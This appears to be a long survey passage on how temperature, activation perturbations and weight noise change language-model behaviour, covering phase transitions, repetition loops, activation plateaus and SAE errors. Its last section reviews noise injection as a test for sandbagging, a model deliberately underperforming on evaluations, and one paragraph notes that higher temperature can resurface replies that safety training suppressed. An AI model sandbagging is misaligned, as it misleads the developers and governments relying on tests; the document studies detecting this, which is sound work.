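50,000 exp(−15/T) / (1 + 50,000 exp(−15/T))

The combined probability of the other tokens is about 1.5% at T = 1, 16% at T = 1.2, 69% at T = 1.5 and 97% at T = 2. Even at T = 2, the likely token is 1,800 times as likely as any other single token, but there are 50,000 others. If there were only 500, their combined probability would be 2% at T = 1.5 and 22% at T = 2.

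If the top token's logit is 15 above those of 50,000 equally scored alternatives, the alternatives' combined probability passes one half at T = 15/ln 50,000, or about 1.39. Raising the temperature slightly past that point changes most draws from sensible to random, even though the logits are the same. Vocabulary size alone can therefore cause a sudden collapse into gibberish. Feedback probably makes the collapse sharper, since a random token in the text gives the network less useful context for the next step.

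Real logits don't fall into two neat levels, but high temperature affects them in the same way. According to *Top-nσ* (2024), the vast majority of a model's logits follow a bell curve, which it treats as noise, and a small informative group sits above them. At high temperature, most sampled tokens come from the noise. *The Geometry of Language Model Logits* (2026) describes the logits of the top-ranked tokens as falling roughly in proportion to the logarithm of their rank r. Their probabilities at temperature T are then proportional to r^(−α/T), for some constant α. If α is 2, the tenth-ranked token has a hundredth of the top token's probability at T = 1 and a tenth of it at T = 2.

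In *Restoring Exploration after Post-Training* (2026), every model tested at T = 2 failed to complete most of its responses. This is unsurprising because a response ends when the program draws a special end marker, and T = 2 spreads probability across the whole vocabulary, making the marker less likely to be drawn where a response would normally end.

### Phase transitions in generated text

In physics, a phase transition is a sudden change in a system's overall behaviour, as when a heated magnet loses its magnetism. At some transitions, the correlation between two parts of the system falls off as a power law, in proportion to the distance between them raised to a fixed negative power. This is much slower than the exponential fall-off usual in a disordered system. Several teams have looked for such a transition in generated text, partly because human writing also has power-law correlations.

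In *Phase Transitions in the Output Distribution of Large Language Models*, Arnold, Schäfer and colleagues (2024) sampled 20,480 ten-token continuations of one prompt at each temperature from Pythia 70M, a very small language model. They then calculated how well an ideal classifier could tell texts sampled just below a given temperature from texts sampled just above it. The score peaked near T = 0.02 and again near T = 0.5. The output was practically fixed below the lower peak, varied but sensible between the peaks, and random above the upper one. The lower peak probably reflects near-ties between the most likely tokens. If the top two logits differ by 0.1, the top token is 148 times as likely as the runner-up at T = 0.02, but only 2.7 times as likely at T = 0.1.

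Arnold and colleagues also found a transition like the upper one in a model that draws each word by its overall frequency, regardless of the words before it. Such a model has no grammar or feedback, so the peak near 0.5 is not, on its own, evidence that Pythia has learned how words depend on one another. Arnold and colleagues suggest calling it a crossover rather than a phase transition, and they found that the results depended strongly on the prompt.

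The best evidence for a real transition comes from Nakaishi, Nishikawa and Hukushima's *Phase transition in large language models and the criticality of natural languages* (2026). They generated 10,000 texts at most temperatures with Pythia 160M and replaced every word with its part of speech, such as noun or verb. They measured how much more often two positions both held proper nouns than if the positions were independent. At T = 0.4, this excess levelled off above zero as the distance between positions grew, because the texts repeated themselves. At T = 1, it fell as a power law with an exponent of about 0.2, so a tenfold increase in distance reduced it by only 37%. At T = 1.6, it fell clearly faster. The total correlation over all pairs of positions kept growing with text length below T ≈ 1 and stopped growing above it. They found the same pattern in Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion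 parameters and in models trained on five other languages.

A model that draws words by frequency alone would show no correlation at any distance or temperature, so this result reflects something the network learned. Checkpoints saved during training also suggest this. The transition was absent at steps 0 and 16 and appeared around step 128 of 143,000. Repetition with many different periods appeared later, around step 1,000.

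Nakaishi and colleagues also argue that natural language itself sits at a critical point, partly because the model's predictions match human text best at T = 1, close to the transition. This part of the argument is weaker, because training optimises the match at T = 1, so the match should be best there whether or not a transition is nearby. Training's choice of temperature does not, however, explain why the transition also falls near 1.

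In *States of LLM-Generated Texts and Phase Transitions Between Them*, Mikhaylovskiy (2025) had two small models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Phi-3-Mini, write long continuations of the opening of *Moby-Dick*. Mikhaylovskiy represented each word by a vector that reflects its meaning and measured how similar words were at increasing distances in the text. At low temperatures the texts were periodic. One kept cycling through the devouring of a man, a whale and a ship. At high temperatures they decayed from nonsense into strings of broken words. Between 0.7 and 1, power-law correlations held over distances of up to about 2,000 words and then disappeared, which suggests that these models had learned to keep a text coherent for a few pages but no longer. Mikhaylovskiy puts the end of the periodic phase at about 0.8, but the temperatures tested were 0.3 apart, so it could be anywhere between 0.7 and 1.

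*Phase Transitions in Large Language Models and the O(N) Model* (Sun and Haghighat, 2025) reports a higher transition temperature, about 1.2. Sun and Haghighat tested six Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, and scored the generated texts by the dot products between their token vectors. Above the transition, the scores moved back towards those of meaningful text for the three smaller models but not for the three larger ones. They conclude that large models are aware that they are producing nonsense and small ones are not. This goes far beyond the evidence, because the score only measures how the tokens in a text relate to one another, and the small models may just have produced a different kind of nonsense. A fairer test of awareness would ask every model to tell nonsense from sense in the same set of texts.

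There is no single temperature at which language models break down. These teams reported values from 0.5 to 1.2, but they used different models, prompts and measures, so all of them could be right.

### Power laws without a critical temperature

In *Power-Law Correlations Without Apparent Temperature-Tuned Criticality in Fixed-Tree Hierarchical Languages* (October 2026), Kühn and Rosenow tested whether power laws need a critical temperature. They invented languages in which a text grows as a tree. In the main version, one symbol produces two, each of those produces two more, and after ten rounds there are 1,024 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 16. Because they wrote the rules, they could calculate the exact probability of every next token and sample at any temperature without a neural network.

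They measured the mutual information between the last token and earlier ones, which is how much knowing one token reduces uncertainty about the other. It fell with distance as a power law at every temperature they tested. In the main version, raising the temperature weakened the correlations and made them fall off more steeply, but the change was smooth. They found no plateau at low temperature and no switch to exponential decay at high temperature.

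The shape of the tree could explain why the correlations follow a power law. The path between two tokens runs through their nearest common ancestor, and doubling the distance between them in the text lengthens that path by only about two links. If each link multiplies the correlation by 0.8, doubling the distance multiplies it by 0.64, whatever the starting distance. A quantity that falls by the same factor with every doubling of distance follows a power law. On this account, temperature changes the factor per link, which changes the steepness of the power law but not its form. Kühn and Rosenow offer this as an approximate analogy, not a proof.

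A power law near T = 1 could therefore come from nested structure that the network has learned, such as phrases within sentences within paragraphs, without a critical point. This removes one argument for a transition in real models but leaves others, since Nakaishi and colleagues also found different behaviour on either side of T = 1. The invented languages also have only 16 tokens, so the unlikely tokens can never together outweigh the likely one, as they do in a vocabulary of 50,000. At the highest temperatures, as few as three levels of the tree stood out from the sampling noise, leaving few points for fitting a curve. *Phase transition on a context-sensitive random language model with short range interactions* (2026) does find a transition in another kind of artificial language, though there temperature is a parameter of the grammar, not of the sampling.

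### Hidden states during generation

All these studies examined text, but Johnson and colleagues also examined a model's internal activity. They ran Llama-3.1-70B at 14 temperatures for up to 300 tokens at a time and recorded its hidden states, the activations it computed just before sampling each token. They averaged the states separately for the most repetitive quarter of the runs and the least repetitive quarter, and took the difference between the two averages as a direction. In 140 new runs, the average position of the states along this direction predicted how repetitive the text was, with a rank correlation of 0.93. Between T = 0.7 and T = 0.8, repetition dropped sharply and the typical position changed sign.

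Temperature cannot directly change the activations, so this shift must have come from the different text that was sampled and fed back into the network. Among runs at the same temperature, the correlation was still 0.57, so the direction tracks the text and not just the temperature.

The team then pushed the activations along the direction during generation. At T = 1, the strongest push raised the share of repeated four-word sequences by 26 percentage points (95% interval 10 to 43). The direction can therefore cause repetition, although this doesn't establish that it does so without a push. The team also pushed the activations in four other directions at right angles to the original. Across all the pushes, the change in repetition had a correlation of only 0.20 with the immediate change in position along the original direction, but 0.84 with the change at later steps. One plausible reading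 is that a push alters some tokens, and the altered text then causes most of the change in repetition.

Johnson and colleagues sorted 12,000 continuations from 11 models into a repetitive group and a complex or noisy group. The second group's share passed one half at an average temperature of 0.52 and reached 93% at T = 1. The entropy of this split, which measures how evenly the texts are divided, rose and then fell as the temperature went up. Any share that climbs from near 0 to near 1 produces the same curve, because the entropy of a two-way split always peaks at half and half. They make this curve their headline claim and compare it to an unusual state of matter, but it doesn't mean that the texts themselves become more orderly.

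### Repetition loops at zero temperature

Low temperature can also take a network out of its normal regime, even though each token is the one the network rated most likely. In *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, Roig (March 2026) tested 35 models with publicly available weights on questions about documents supplied in the prompt, and counted answers that reached the length limit as endless loops. With 32,000 tokens of context, most models had almost none. Loops became more common with longer contexts and were nearly always most common at T = 0.

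| Model and context length | T = 0 | T = 0.4 | T = 0.7 | T = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, 128,000 tokens | 14.05% | 10.64% | 6.34% | 2.05% |
| GLM 4.6, 200,000 tokens | 4.64% | 3.79% | 2.15% | 0.14% |
| GLM 4.7, 200,000 tokens | 2.59% | 1.57% | 0.34% | 0.05% |

Greedy decoding still gave the best overall accuracy in 54 of 90 combinations of model, context length and hardware, so loops are a drawback to weigh against a modest gain in accuracy.

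According to Roig, greedy decoding cannot leave a repeating pattern once that pattern becomes the most likely continuation. Suppose a loop is ten tokens long and the program has a 1% chance of leaving it at each token. The loop then survives ten rounds 37% of the time. If the chance of leaving is 0.1%, it survives 90% of the time, and at T = 0 it never ends unless another token becomes more likely. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) shows that during greedy loops the final-layer activations settle into a periodic orbit, returning to nearly the same point each time the phrase repeats. Repeating the phrase does not guarantee this, because the text that the network processes gets longer with every round.

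Loops also depend on what a model has learned. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) tested reasoning models on problems from a high-school mathematics contest. All of them looped at low temperature, and smaller models looped more than larger ones in the same family. Under greedy decoding, OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of its responses, while the larger model that had produced its training examples barely looped. Greedy decoding can't explain that difference, since both models used it. The paper attributes loops partly to small errors in what the smaller model learned, which greedy decoding repeats and amplifies.

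### What unlikely text is evidence of

Raising the temperature T can reveal how a model ranks unlikely continuations, which is useful to someone who sees only text and cannot read the full ranking from the logits of a single run. If one token opens the response ten times as often as another at T = 2, it is 10², or 100, times as likely at T = 1. This conversion works only for the first token, because later tokens follow different texts, and it fails if the sampling program discards unlikely tokens before drawing.

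*From Confidence to Collapse in LLM Factual Robustness* (2025) similarly raises the temperature until a model loses confidence in a factual answer, and treats a high "breaking" temperature as one sign that the model stores the fact robustly. This temperature depends on both the answer's lead and the number of competing tokens. In the earlier example, the likely token's probability drops below one half at T = 1.39 with 50,000 competing tokens and at T = 2.41 with 500, though its lead is the same. Comparing facts within one model is therefore safer than comparing models with different vocabularies.

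Each sampled token becomes part of the model's context, so sampling can show how well a model recovers from odd text. Mikhaylovskiy saw some long texts at moderate temperatures turn from gibberish back into readable prose and later decay again. One could measure recovery properly by generating strange passages at high temperature, returning to T = 1, and counting how often the continuations become coherent.

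High temperature can't reveal a hidden personality or suppressed thoughts. A chatbot at T = 2 might write that it is trapped and has a secret name, but temperature can't single out suppressed material. It gives two tokens with the same logit exactly the same boost, even if one begins a confession and the other is a misspelling. Once a strange opening is in the text, the network continues it much as it would if a user had typed it, and stories about trapped machines are common in human writing. This is easy to check by pasting the opening into a fresh run at T = 1. If the confession follows there too, the high temperature contributed only the opening.

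Safety training can make some replies unlikely without removing them, and a higher temperature can bring them back. Developers should want to know when this happens. If the first token of a refusal has a logit 5 higher than the first token of a harmful answer, and no other token matters, the harmful answer begins 0.7% of the time at T = 1 and 7.6% of the time at T = 2. Since it already begins about once in 150 attempts at T = 1, sampling the same prompt a few thousand times at that ordinary setting would find it too, without the odd text that a higher temperature adds.

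## How far activations can be pushed before the output changes

Temperature changes a network's activations only through the sampled text. Researchers can also change an activation directly, by a chosen amount in a chosen direction, and measure how much the output changes. Small changes usually have almost no effect, but as the change grows, most of the shift in output happens within a narrow range of sizes. Researchers have used this pattern to look for the directions a model uses in its computation, though some early results depended heavily on the choice of comparison directions.

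### Rotating an activation

The experiment starts with a residual-stream activation a, usually at the last token of a prompt, and a direction d. Adding d to a would change its length as well as its direction, so researchers often rotate a toward d and keep its length fixed:

a(α) = cos(α) a + sin(α) ‖a‖ d⊥ / ‖d⊥‖

Here ‖a‖ is the length of a, α is the angle of rotation, and d⊥ is the part of d at right angles to a. Rotating by 0 degrees leaves the activation unchanged, while rotating by 90 degrees leaves no component in its original direction. The researcher replaces a with a(α), runs the remaining layers and compares the result with an unaltered run. The difference can be measured by the distance between the two runs' activations in a late layer, or by the KL divergence between their next-token distributions, which is 0 when the distributions match and grows as they differ. Repeating this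 at many angles gives a curve of the difference against the angle.

In *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) rotated early activations of GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model, on ten-token passages of web text. The KL divergence from the original output barely changed until the angle reached about 40 degrees. A rotation of that size is a large displacement, moving the activation by 2 sin(20°), or about 0.68, times its original length.

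They then started from artificial activations, drawn from a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance as the natural ones (the covariance records how much each coordinate varies and how the coordinates vary together). The output began to change as soon as they moved away from these points. In GPT-2, the flat stretch, or activation plateau, therefore surrounds natural activations but not these artificial ones.

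### Stable regions

If every natural activation has a plateau around it, the output should change little near both ends of a path between two activations and sharply somewhere in between. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, using pairs of prompts such as "The house at the end of the street was very" and "The house at the end of the street was in". They took the two activations after the first layer and moved in a straight line from one to the other. The output stayed close to the first prompt's, jumped, and then stayed close to the second's. They call these plateaus stable regions.

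For similar prompts, such as two that ended in "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the curve was almost straight. The researchers interpret this to mean that both activations lie in one region. This is plausible, but they divided each curve by its final value, so a straight line doesn't by itself show that the total change was small.

Training produces these regions. Across 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts, randomly initialized models gave nearly straight curves, and the jump became sharper as training went on. It was also sharper in larger models, up to 7 billion parameters, the largest size tested. Several other model families gave similar results. Gemma did not, although later work found plateaus in Gemma-2-9B.

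The stable regions are also much larger than the pieces into which the network's units divide activation space. On a path that crossed only one boundary between stable regions, hundreds or thousands of units in the last layer changed sign.

In *Activation plateaus*, Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025) traced the effect to particular parts of GPT-2 Large. Plateaus became flatter, and the boundaries between them sharper, with each additional layer between the change and the measurement. We would expect this if each layer slightly shrinks small displacements. If ten layers each removed 20% of a displacement, only about 11% would be left.

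To find out which part of a layer caused the plateaus, researchers fixed the output of either the attention heads or the MLPs at its average along the path. Fixing attention changed little, but fixing the MLPs removed the plateaus completely. The MLPs' outputs also responded most strongly to small changes in their inputs near a boundary. Plateaus survived in a version of the model without layer normalization, the rescaling step before each part of a layer. That version was first trained with layer normalization and then adapted to work without it, so the result shows only that a model can have plateaus without the step.

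### Why computing in superposition would need error correction

Heimersheim and Mendel tested a theoretical prediction. In superposition, as in the pentagon example, active features cause false readings along other features' directions. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens when a network has to compute with features stored this way.

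The basic task is to detect, for every pair of features, whether both are present. One layer can provably do this with far fewer units than there are pairs, provided that few features are active at once. Each unit detects whether at least two features from a random subset are present. Averaging over the units whose subsets contain a given pair gives an approximate answer for that pair, with some error because other features in those subsets interfere.

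The next layer takes in these errors and adds its own. Suppose a feature should read 0 when absent and 1 when present, the first layer's readings are off by 0.05, and each further layer multiplies the error by 1.5. After eight more layers the error is 1.28, more than the difference between absent and present. Hänni and colleagues therefore add layers that correct errors. A network d units wide can then imitate a logical circuit about d^1.5 wide, across many layers of computation.

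A simple correction step is 2 ReLU(x − 0.25) − 2 ReLU(x − 0.75), which turns any reading x below 0.25 into 0 and any above 0.75 into 1. A network with steps like this would have plateaus, since small changes in a reading disappear. It would also be more sensitive in some directions than in others. In a stream with 4,096 dimensions, a push of length 1 in a random direction typically changes the reading along any one feature by about 1/64, well below the 0.25 threshold, while the same push along that feature's direction changes its reading by 1.

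The theory predicts that a push along a feature's direction will leave the plateau sooner than a push spread over many features. Later work calls this property feature-specific error correction.

A commenter on Heimersheim and Mendel's post objected that none of this requires superposition. A well-behaved model has to give similar outputs for many slightly different inputs, so its natural activations should have plateaus. If it reads information along certain directions, it will also be more sensitive along them. Heimersheim replied that this explains why a model should be robust but not how it achieves that. Still, the objection means that a plateau alone is weak evidence for superposition, and that useful evidence has to come from comparing directions.

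### The dispute over sparse autoencoder errors

In March 2024, Wes Gurnee replaced activations in GPT-2 small with their reconstructions from sparse autoencoders (SAEs), and compared the effect with that of random points at the same distance from the original activations. The reconstructions changed the next-token probabilities about 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as the random points did. Gurnee called the reconstruction errors pathological because they suggested that SAEs were missing something the model relied on.

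The random points were a weak comparison. Natural activations vary a great deal along some directions and hardly at all along others. A direction drawn uniformly at random lies largely along those where natural activations barely vary, and training puts little pressure on later layers to respond to changes there.

Heimersheim and Mendel had tried to avoid this problem by moving activations toward artificial ones with natural covariance. They found that activations left the plateau sooner when moved toward other natural activations, which seemed to support the theory. In *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, Lee and Heimersheim (2024) found a flaw in this comparison too. The direction from an activation a to a target x is x − a, so a push along it also subtracts part of the original activation and weakens the features already present. They removed this component by using the difference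 between two unrelated activations, x₁ − x₂. Differences between natural activations then had almost the same effect as differences between artificial ones.

Heimersheim added a note to the earlier post saying that this flaw may largely explain its result on sensitive directions. It may not explain the whole result, because Heimersheim and Mendel had seen the same ranking when they used rotation. The subtraction matters when researchers add a direction, but the rotation formula discards any part of d that lies along a.

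Lee and Heimersheim then repeated Gurnee's experiment and confirmed that SAE reconstructions disturb the output much more than uniformly random points do. Most of the anomaly disappeared against the new baselines, and the reconstructions and the artificial differences had nearly the same effect at layer 6. The match varied considerably at other layers. Lee says in a forum version of the paper that the cause could lie in the baseline, in the SAEs or in particular layers of GPT-2.

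Gurnee's measurement was therefore correct, but it didn't show that SAE errors are unusually harmful. The better baseline doesn't show that they are harmless, either. According to *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), a linear function of the original activation can predict about half of the error vector and more than 90% of its length. Errors this predictable are systematic, so a random direction was unlikely to resemble them.

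SAEs trained to preserve the model's predictions, rather than to rebuild the activation closely, raise a different worry. Lee suggests that they keep the output stable by using parts of activation space that natural activations seldom occupy. When Lee and Heimersheim lengthened these SAEs' errors, the output stayed nearly constant up to a length of about 50 and then changed abruptly. For comparison, two natural activations at the layer they tested are about 82 apart on average.

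### Activations built from SAE directions

If an activation is just a sum of SAE directions, swapping those directions for similar ones should produce another activation that the model treats as natural. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (Giglemiani, Petrova et al., 2024) tests this with two kinds of synthetic activation. The simpler kind replaces each active SAE direction with another that is active about equally often, keeping the original strength. The structured kind also reproduces the angles between the strongest direction and each of the others.

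They moved natural activations toward targets of each kind and recorded where the output changed fastest. The average length of the move at that point was 20.6 for natural targets, 21.7 for structured ones, 24.8 for simple ones and 26.2 for points drawn from a normal distribution. The structured targets gave results close to the natural ones, so the relations between SAE directions seem to matter as well as which directions are present. But the directions of movement all include the subtraction that Lee and Heimersheim criticised, and the simple targets were also farther away, which accounts for part of their difference from the natural ones.

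When perturbations started from synthetic activations, even the structured synthetic activations had less distinct plateaus than natural ones. Further tests indicated that SAE reconstruction error contributed little to this difference. An activation can therefore be a good target for perturbations and still be less robust than a natural one, so experimenters who build activations from SAE directions shouldn't assume that the model processes them like natural activations.

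### Single directions against their mixtures

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, tested whether a model is more sensitive to a candidate feature direction than to a mixture of that direction and another candidate. This is a much stricter test than checking only whether the model is sensitive to the candidate direction. A model with feature-specific error correction should respond less to the mixture, because the mixture splits the push between two features, so it takes a larger total push for either to reach its threshold.

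In one experiment, researchers rotated activations at layer 2 of Gemma-2-9B and measured the response near the end of the model, taking the median over 30 short prompts. The plateau-breaking angle is the smallest angle at which the response passes a threshold. For each pair of directions, they set the threshold at half the maximum response of the less responsive direction, so that both directions could reach it.

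Suppose that the two directions, adjusted to be at right angles, break the plateau at angles α₁ and α₂. A mixture has an angle φ of its own, which is 0 for the first direction alone, 45 degrees for an even mixture and 90 degrees for the second direction alone. The team fitted the mixtures' plateau-breaking angles α with the equation

(sin α cos φ / sin α₁)^p + (sin α sin φ / sin α₂)^p = 1

This describes a superellipse, whose shape depends on the exponent p. At p = 2 the curve is a circle in these rescaled coordinates, and only the overall size of the push matters. As p grows, the curve approaches a square, where the plateau breaks only when the push along at least one direction reaches that direction's threshold.

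If both directions break the plateau at the same angle, the equation for an even mixture reduces to

sin α / sin α₁ = √2 · 2^(−1/p)

At p = 2 the ratio is 1, so the mixture needs no extra push. It needs about 5% more at p = 2.3, about 6% more at p = 2.4, and 41% more in the limiting case of a square. If a push along each single direction leaves the plateau at 20 degrees, a push along an even mixture with p = 2.3 leaves it at about 21 degrees.

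They tested three kinds of candidate feature direction:

- Contrastive directions are the average difference between activations on matched prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". The team made 33 of them, covering concepts such as gender and wealth, ten natural languages and nine programming languages.
- MELBO directions come from a search for the direction that changes a later layer most, without any labelled examples.
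- SAE directions are those that a sparse autoencoder used most on a sample of web text.

The other three kinds served as controls. PCA directions, from principal component analysis, are those along which natural activations vary most. Random directions are sampled uniformly. For a random-difference direction, the team averaged 30 differences between activations, as for a contrastive direction, but paired the prompts at random so that they shared no concept. The last column below follows from the mean exponent and the formula for an even mixture.

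| Type of direction | Mean p (95% interval) | Median p | Extra push for an even mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.42 (2.29–2.62) | 2.30 | 6.2% |
| SAE | 2.28 (2.14–2.47) | 2.19 | 4.3% |
| MELBO | 2.21 (2.01–2.42) | 2.16 | 3.3% |
| Random-difference | 2.05 (2.00–2.10) | 2.02 | 0.8% |
| PCA | 2.03 (1.94–2.12) | 1.97 | 0.5% |
| Random | 2.03 (2.00–2.07) | 2.02 | 0.5% |

The random-difference control is the most important here. Its directions inherit the covariance of natural activations, yet their exponent is close to 2, which rules out the explanation that overturned the earlier results. The control is not perfectly matched, because the random pairs came from web text and the contrastive pairs from prompts written for the purpose. The evidence is strongest for contrastive directions, whose median exponent stayed between 2.11 and 2.50 across six models and many changes of layer,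 threshold and measure, and weakest for MELBO, whose interval only just excludes 2 and overlaps those of the controls.

The effect is real but small, though it could be larger than measured because the directions are imperfect. When the team rotated contrastive directions toward random ones, the exponent fell steadily from about 2.4 to 2. In a small artificial network built to correct errors, where the team knew the true features, the exponent was between 3 and 3.4, which means an extra push of 12 to 15%. Directions with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to those features gave only 2.3 to 2.6, much like the language models. The language models' exponent of 2.3 is therefore a plausible underestimate, but the artificial network is too unlike a language model to show how large the true value is.

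The theory requires an exponent above 2, so finding one matters even when the effect is small. At p = 2, the response depends on a quadratic formula, which can single out at most as many independent directions as the stream has dimensions, fewer than superposition needs. But other mechanisms could also produce an exponent above 2, and the researchers acknowledge in a forum post about the paper that they cannot show directly that models compute in superposition. Plateaus might reflect a more general robustness, or a tendency of later layers to return activations to the manifold. In preliminary work, the team also searched for directions with the highest exponents and found some that did not otherwise behave like features.

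The result for SAE directions seems to conflict with an earlier one. *Finding features in transformers* (March 2026) reported that SAE directions needed much larger angles than contrastive directions to break the plateau, and that they mostly looked like random directions. Both findings can hold because the exponent compares each direction with its own mixtures after rescaling, so a direction can need a large push and still need less than its mixtures do. The two experiments also chose their SAE directions differently.

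### What plateaus mean for larger interventions

Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, mapped the space around and between plateaus in newer models, including Llama 3.1 8B. They sent circles of activations through several layers and measured where the layers pushed neighbouring points apart. Natural activations lay in basins where this stretching was low, and a barrier of high stretching usually separated any two of them. Pairs of artificial activations whose means and variances matched those of natural activations typically shared one basin, with no barrier between them.

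Natural activations also usually grow moderately in length from layer to layer, while artificial ones with the same mean and covariance often shrink. At the best layer, a natural activation grew more than an artificial one in 96.5% to 99.7% of comparisons, depending on the model. So although matching the covariance corrected the earlier baselines, it still leaves a difference that the model's layers respond to.

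As the artificial activations passed through more layers, their growth rate approached that of natural activations. Finlayson and colleagues interpret this as error correction that moves activations back toward natural regions. The artificial activations may still have differed from natural ones in ways other than growth.

An intervention that has no effect may therefore have been too small to leave the plateau. If deleting a component displaces the residual stream by an amount that later layers absorb, the unchanged output does not show that the component was idle. Two deletions that have no effect separately could also change the output together, because their combined displacement may cross the edge of the plateau. A push late in the network also has fewer layers in which to fade than the same push made earlier.

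Near a boundary, a slightly stronger push can change the output abruptly, even if the model represents the underlying property as a matter of degree. Beyond the boundary, the activation may be in a region that belongs to different inputs. Finlayson and colleagues found separate basins for English, Chinese and Greek, and they steered English activations into Chinese more reliably by choosing each push so that it neither fell short of the Chinese basin nor overshot it.

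After an intervention pushes an activation into a new region, the model may still write fluent text, because later layers process the activation much as they would a natural one from that region. Fluent output is therefore poor evidence that the intervention was mild, or that the model would ever have reached that state from the original prompt.

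## Random noise as a test for hidden abilities

Most small random changes to an activation fade before they reach the output, and very large ones turn a model's answers into nonsense. Researchers have found intermediate amounts of noise that raise a language model's test score, and they hope to use this effect to catch sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on a test. Developers and governments use tests to judge whether a model is dangerous, so a sandbagging model could mislead them.

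### A fragile behaviour over a robust ability

To add Gaussian noise to a network's weights, a researcher replaces the full list of weights θ with

θ′ = θ + σε

where ε is an equally long list of independent random numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and σ sets the size of the noise. The random seed determines ε, so the researcher can keep the same noise and scale it up or down. Suppose a unit adds up 4,096 inputs, each about 1 in size, using weights of about 0.02. Its sum is typically around 1.3. Noise with σ = 0.005 adds an error of about 0.3, roughly a quarter of that.

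Adding noise to the weights produces a slightly different network, which is then used for the whole test. Activation noise instead adds a random vector to the residual stream, often at a single layer, and leaves the weights unchanged.

*Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (Tice, Kreer et al., 2025) suggests that noise disrupts whatever causes a model to underperform while leaving much of its ability intact. This would make sense if the ability came from long training on varied text and the underperformance was a thinner layer on top. Noise can also weaken trained refusals, perhaps for a similar reason.

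A toy model shows what the hypothesis predicts. Suppose the underperformance stops once a random disturbance exceeds 1 unit in either direction, the ability fails once a separate disturbance exceeds 3, and both disturbances have the same standard deviation. The hidden ability shows when the underperformance has stopped and the ability still works. This happens 32% of the time at a standard deviation of 1, 53% at 2 and 38% at 5, so the score rises and then falls as the noise increases. If the thresholds are swapped, it happens less than 9% of the time at any standard deviation. A model whose score does not rise under noise may therefore still have a hidden ability, because its underperformance may withstand more noise than the ability does.

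### The noise sweep

Tice and colleagues raised the noise level σ from 0 to 0.01, using five random seeds, and divided the best score under noise by the score without it to get what they call the improvement ratio. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, Llama-3-8B had a ratio of 1.055 in its normal state and 1.450 when it was underperforming. For Mistral Large, the ratios were 1.075 and 1.515. A classifier that used the models' responses to noise separated underperforming models from normal ones with 96.2% accuracy.

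That accuracy would be less impressive in practice, where deliberate underperformance may be rare. If one model in a hundred underperformed deliberately, and the classifier was equally accurate on those models and on normal ones, about four in five of the models it flagged would be normal.

The most persuasive result comes from 30 open-ended problems on which Mistral Large underperformed without being instructed to. Noise raised its score from 66.6% to 100%. Guessing almost never solves open-ended problems, and luck is also an unlikely explanation, because a model with an independent two-thirds chance on each problem would get all 30 right about once in 190,000 attempts, far more attempts than any sweep of this kind includes.

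### Lucky runs and low baselines

The ratio uses the best of many noisy scores, which tends to beat the baseline even when noise has no effect on average. Suppose a normal model scores 50% without noise, and its noisy scores also average 50%, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. The best of 50 independent runs will typically be about 54.5%, a ratio of 1.09. The ratios of 1.055 and 1.075 for normal models could therefore occur without any real improvement.

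A low baseline makes the problem worse. With the same spread around a baseline of 20%, the best run gives a ratio of about 1.22, while a model that scores 90% can't exceed 1.11. Underperforming models have lower baselines by definition, so their ratios would tend to be higher even if noise uncovered no hidden abilities. But luck of this size can't account for a ratio of 1.45, which from a baseline of 40% is a gain of 18 points, or nine standard deviations in this example.

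The usual remedy is to choose the best noise on one set of questions and measure its effect on another. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) reports such a test of 18 ordinary models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. For each model, the researchers tried 300 random changes to the weights and kept the 20 that scored highest. On average, only a fifth of those 20 still improved the score on new questions, and in six models none did. Most of the selected changes had apparently scored well on the first set of questions by chance.

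### Scores below chance

Tice and colleagues report an improvement ratio of about 10.3 for Phi-3-medium, a Microsoft model. Since no score can exceed 100%, the baseline must have been below 10%. But a model that guesses at random among four options scores 25%, so noise could have raised the score just by scrambling the choice of letter. Scrambling alone would give a ratio of 3.6 from a baseline of 7%, and the full 10.3 from a baseline of 2.4%.

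The absolute accuracies would show whether noise revealed real knowledge, but the paper gives only their ratio for this model. Before rounding to one decimal place, the ratio is 10.286, and the only pair of whole percentages that produces it is 7% and 72%. If those were the scores, the knowledge was real, because noise raised the model's accuracy far above guessing.

The same check applies to less extreme results, such as the ratio of 1.450 for Llama-3-8B. Scrambling could explain that ratio only if the model's baseline was about 17% or lower. If the baseline was above 25%, scrambling would have reduced the score. An improvement ratio is therefore hard to interpret without the two accuracies and the chance level.

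A score far below chance is informative even before anyone adds noise. On 200 four-option questions, random guessing gets about 50 right, and a model that gets only 20 right is nearly five standard deviations below that. To avoid the right answer so consistently, a model needs some information about which answer is right. Alternatively, the marking program may be rejecting the format of the model's answers. An auditor can distinguish these explanations by checking whether the answers marked wrong were valid options.

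### Noise that improves ordinary models

The test also assumes that noise makes normal models worse, but Gan and Isola (2026) found in *Neural Thickets* that it often makes them better. They measured the share of random weight changes that improved a model's score on a given task, using σ = 0.005, the middle of the range in the earlier sweep. Across Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, the share increased with size, and on some tasks most of the changes helped.

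They rejected the idea that these models had been sandbagging. One of the models that improved substantially was the base version of OLMo3-7B, whose training data and methods are public and include no training to underperform.

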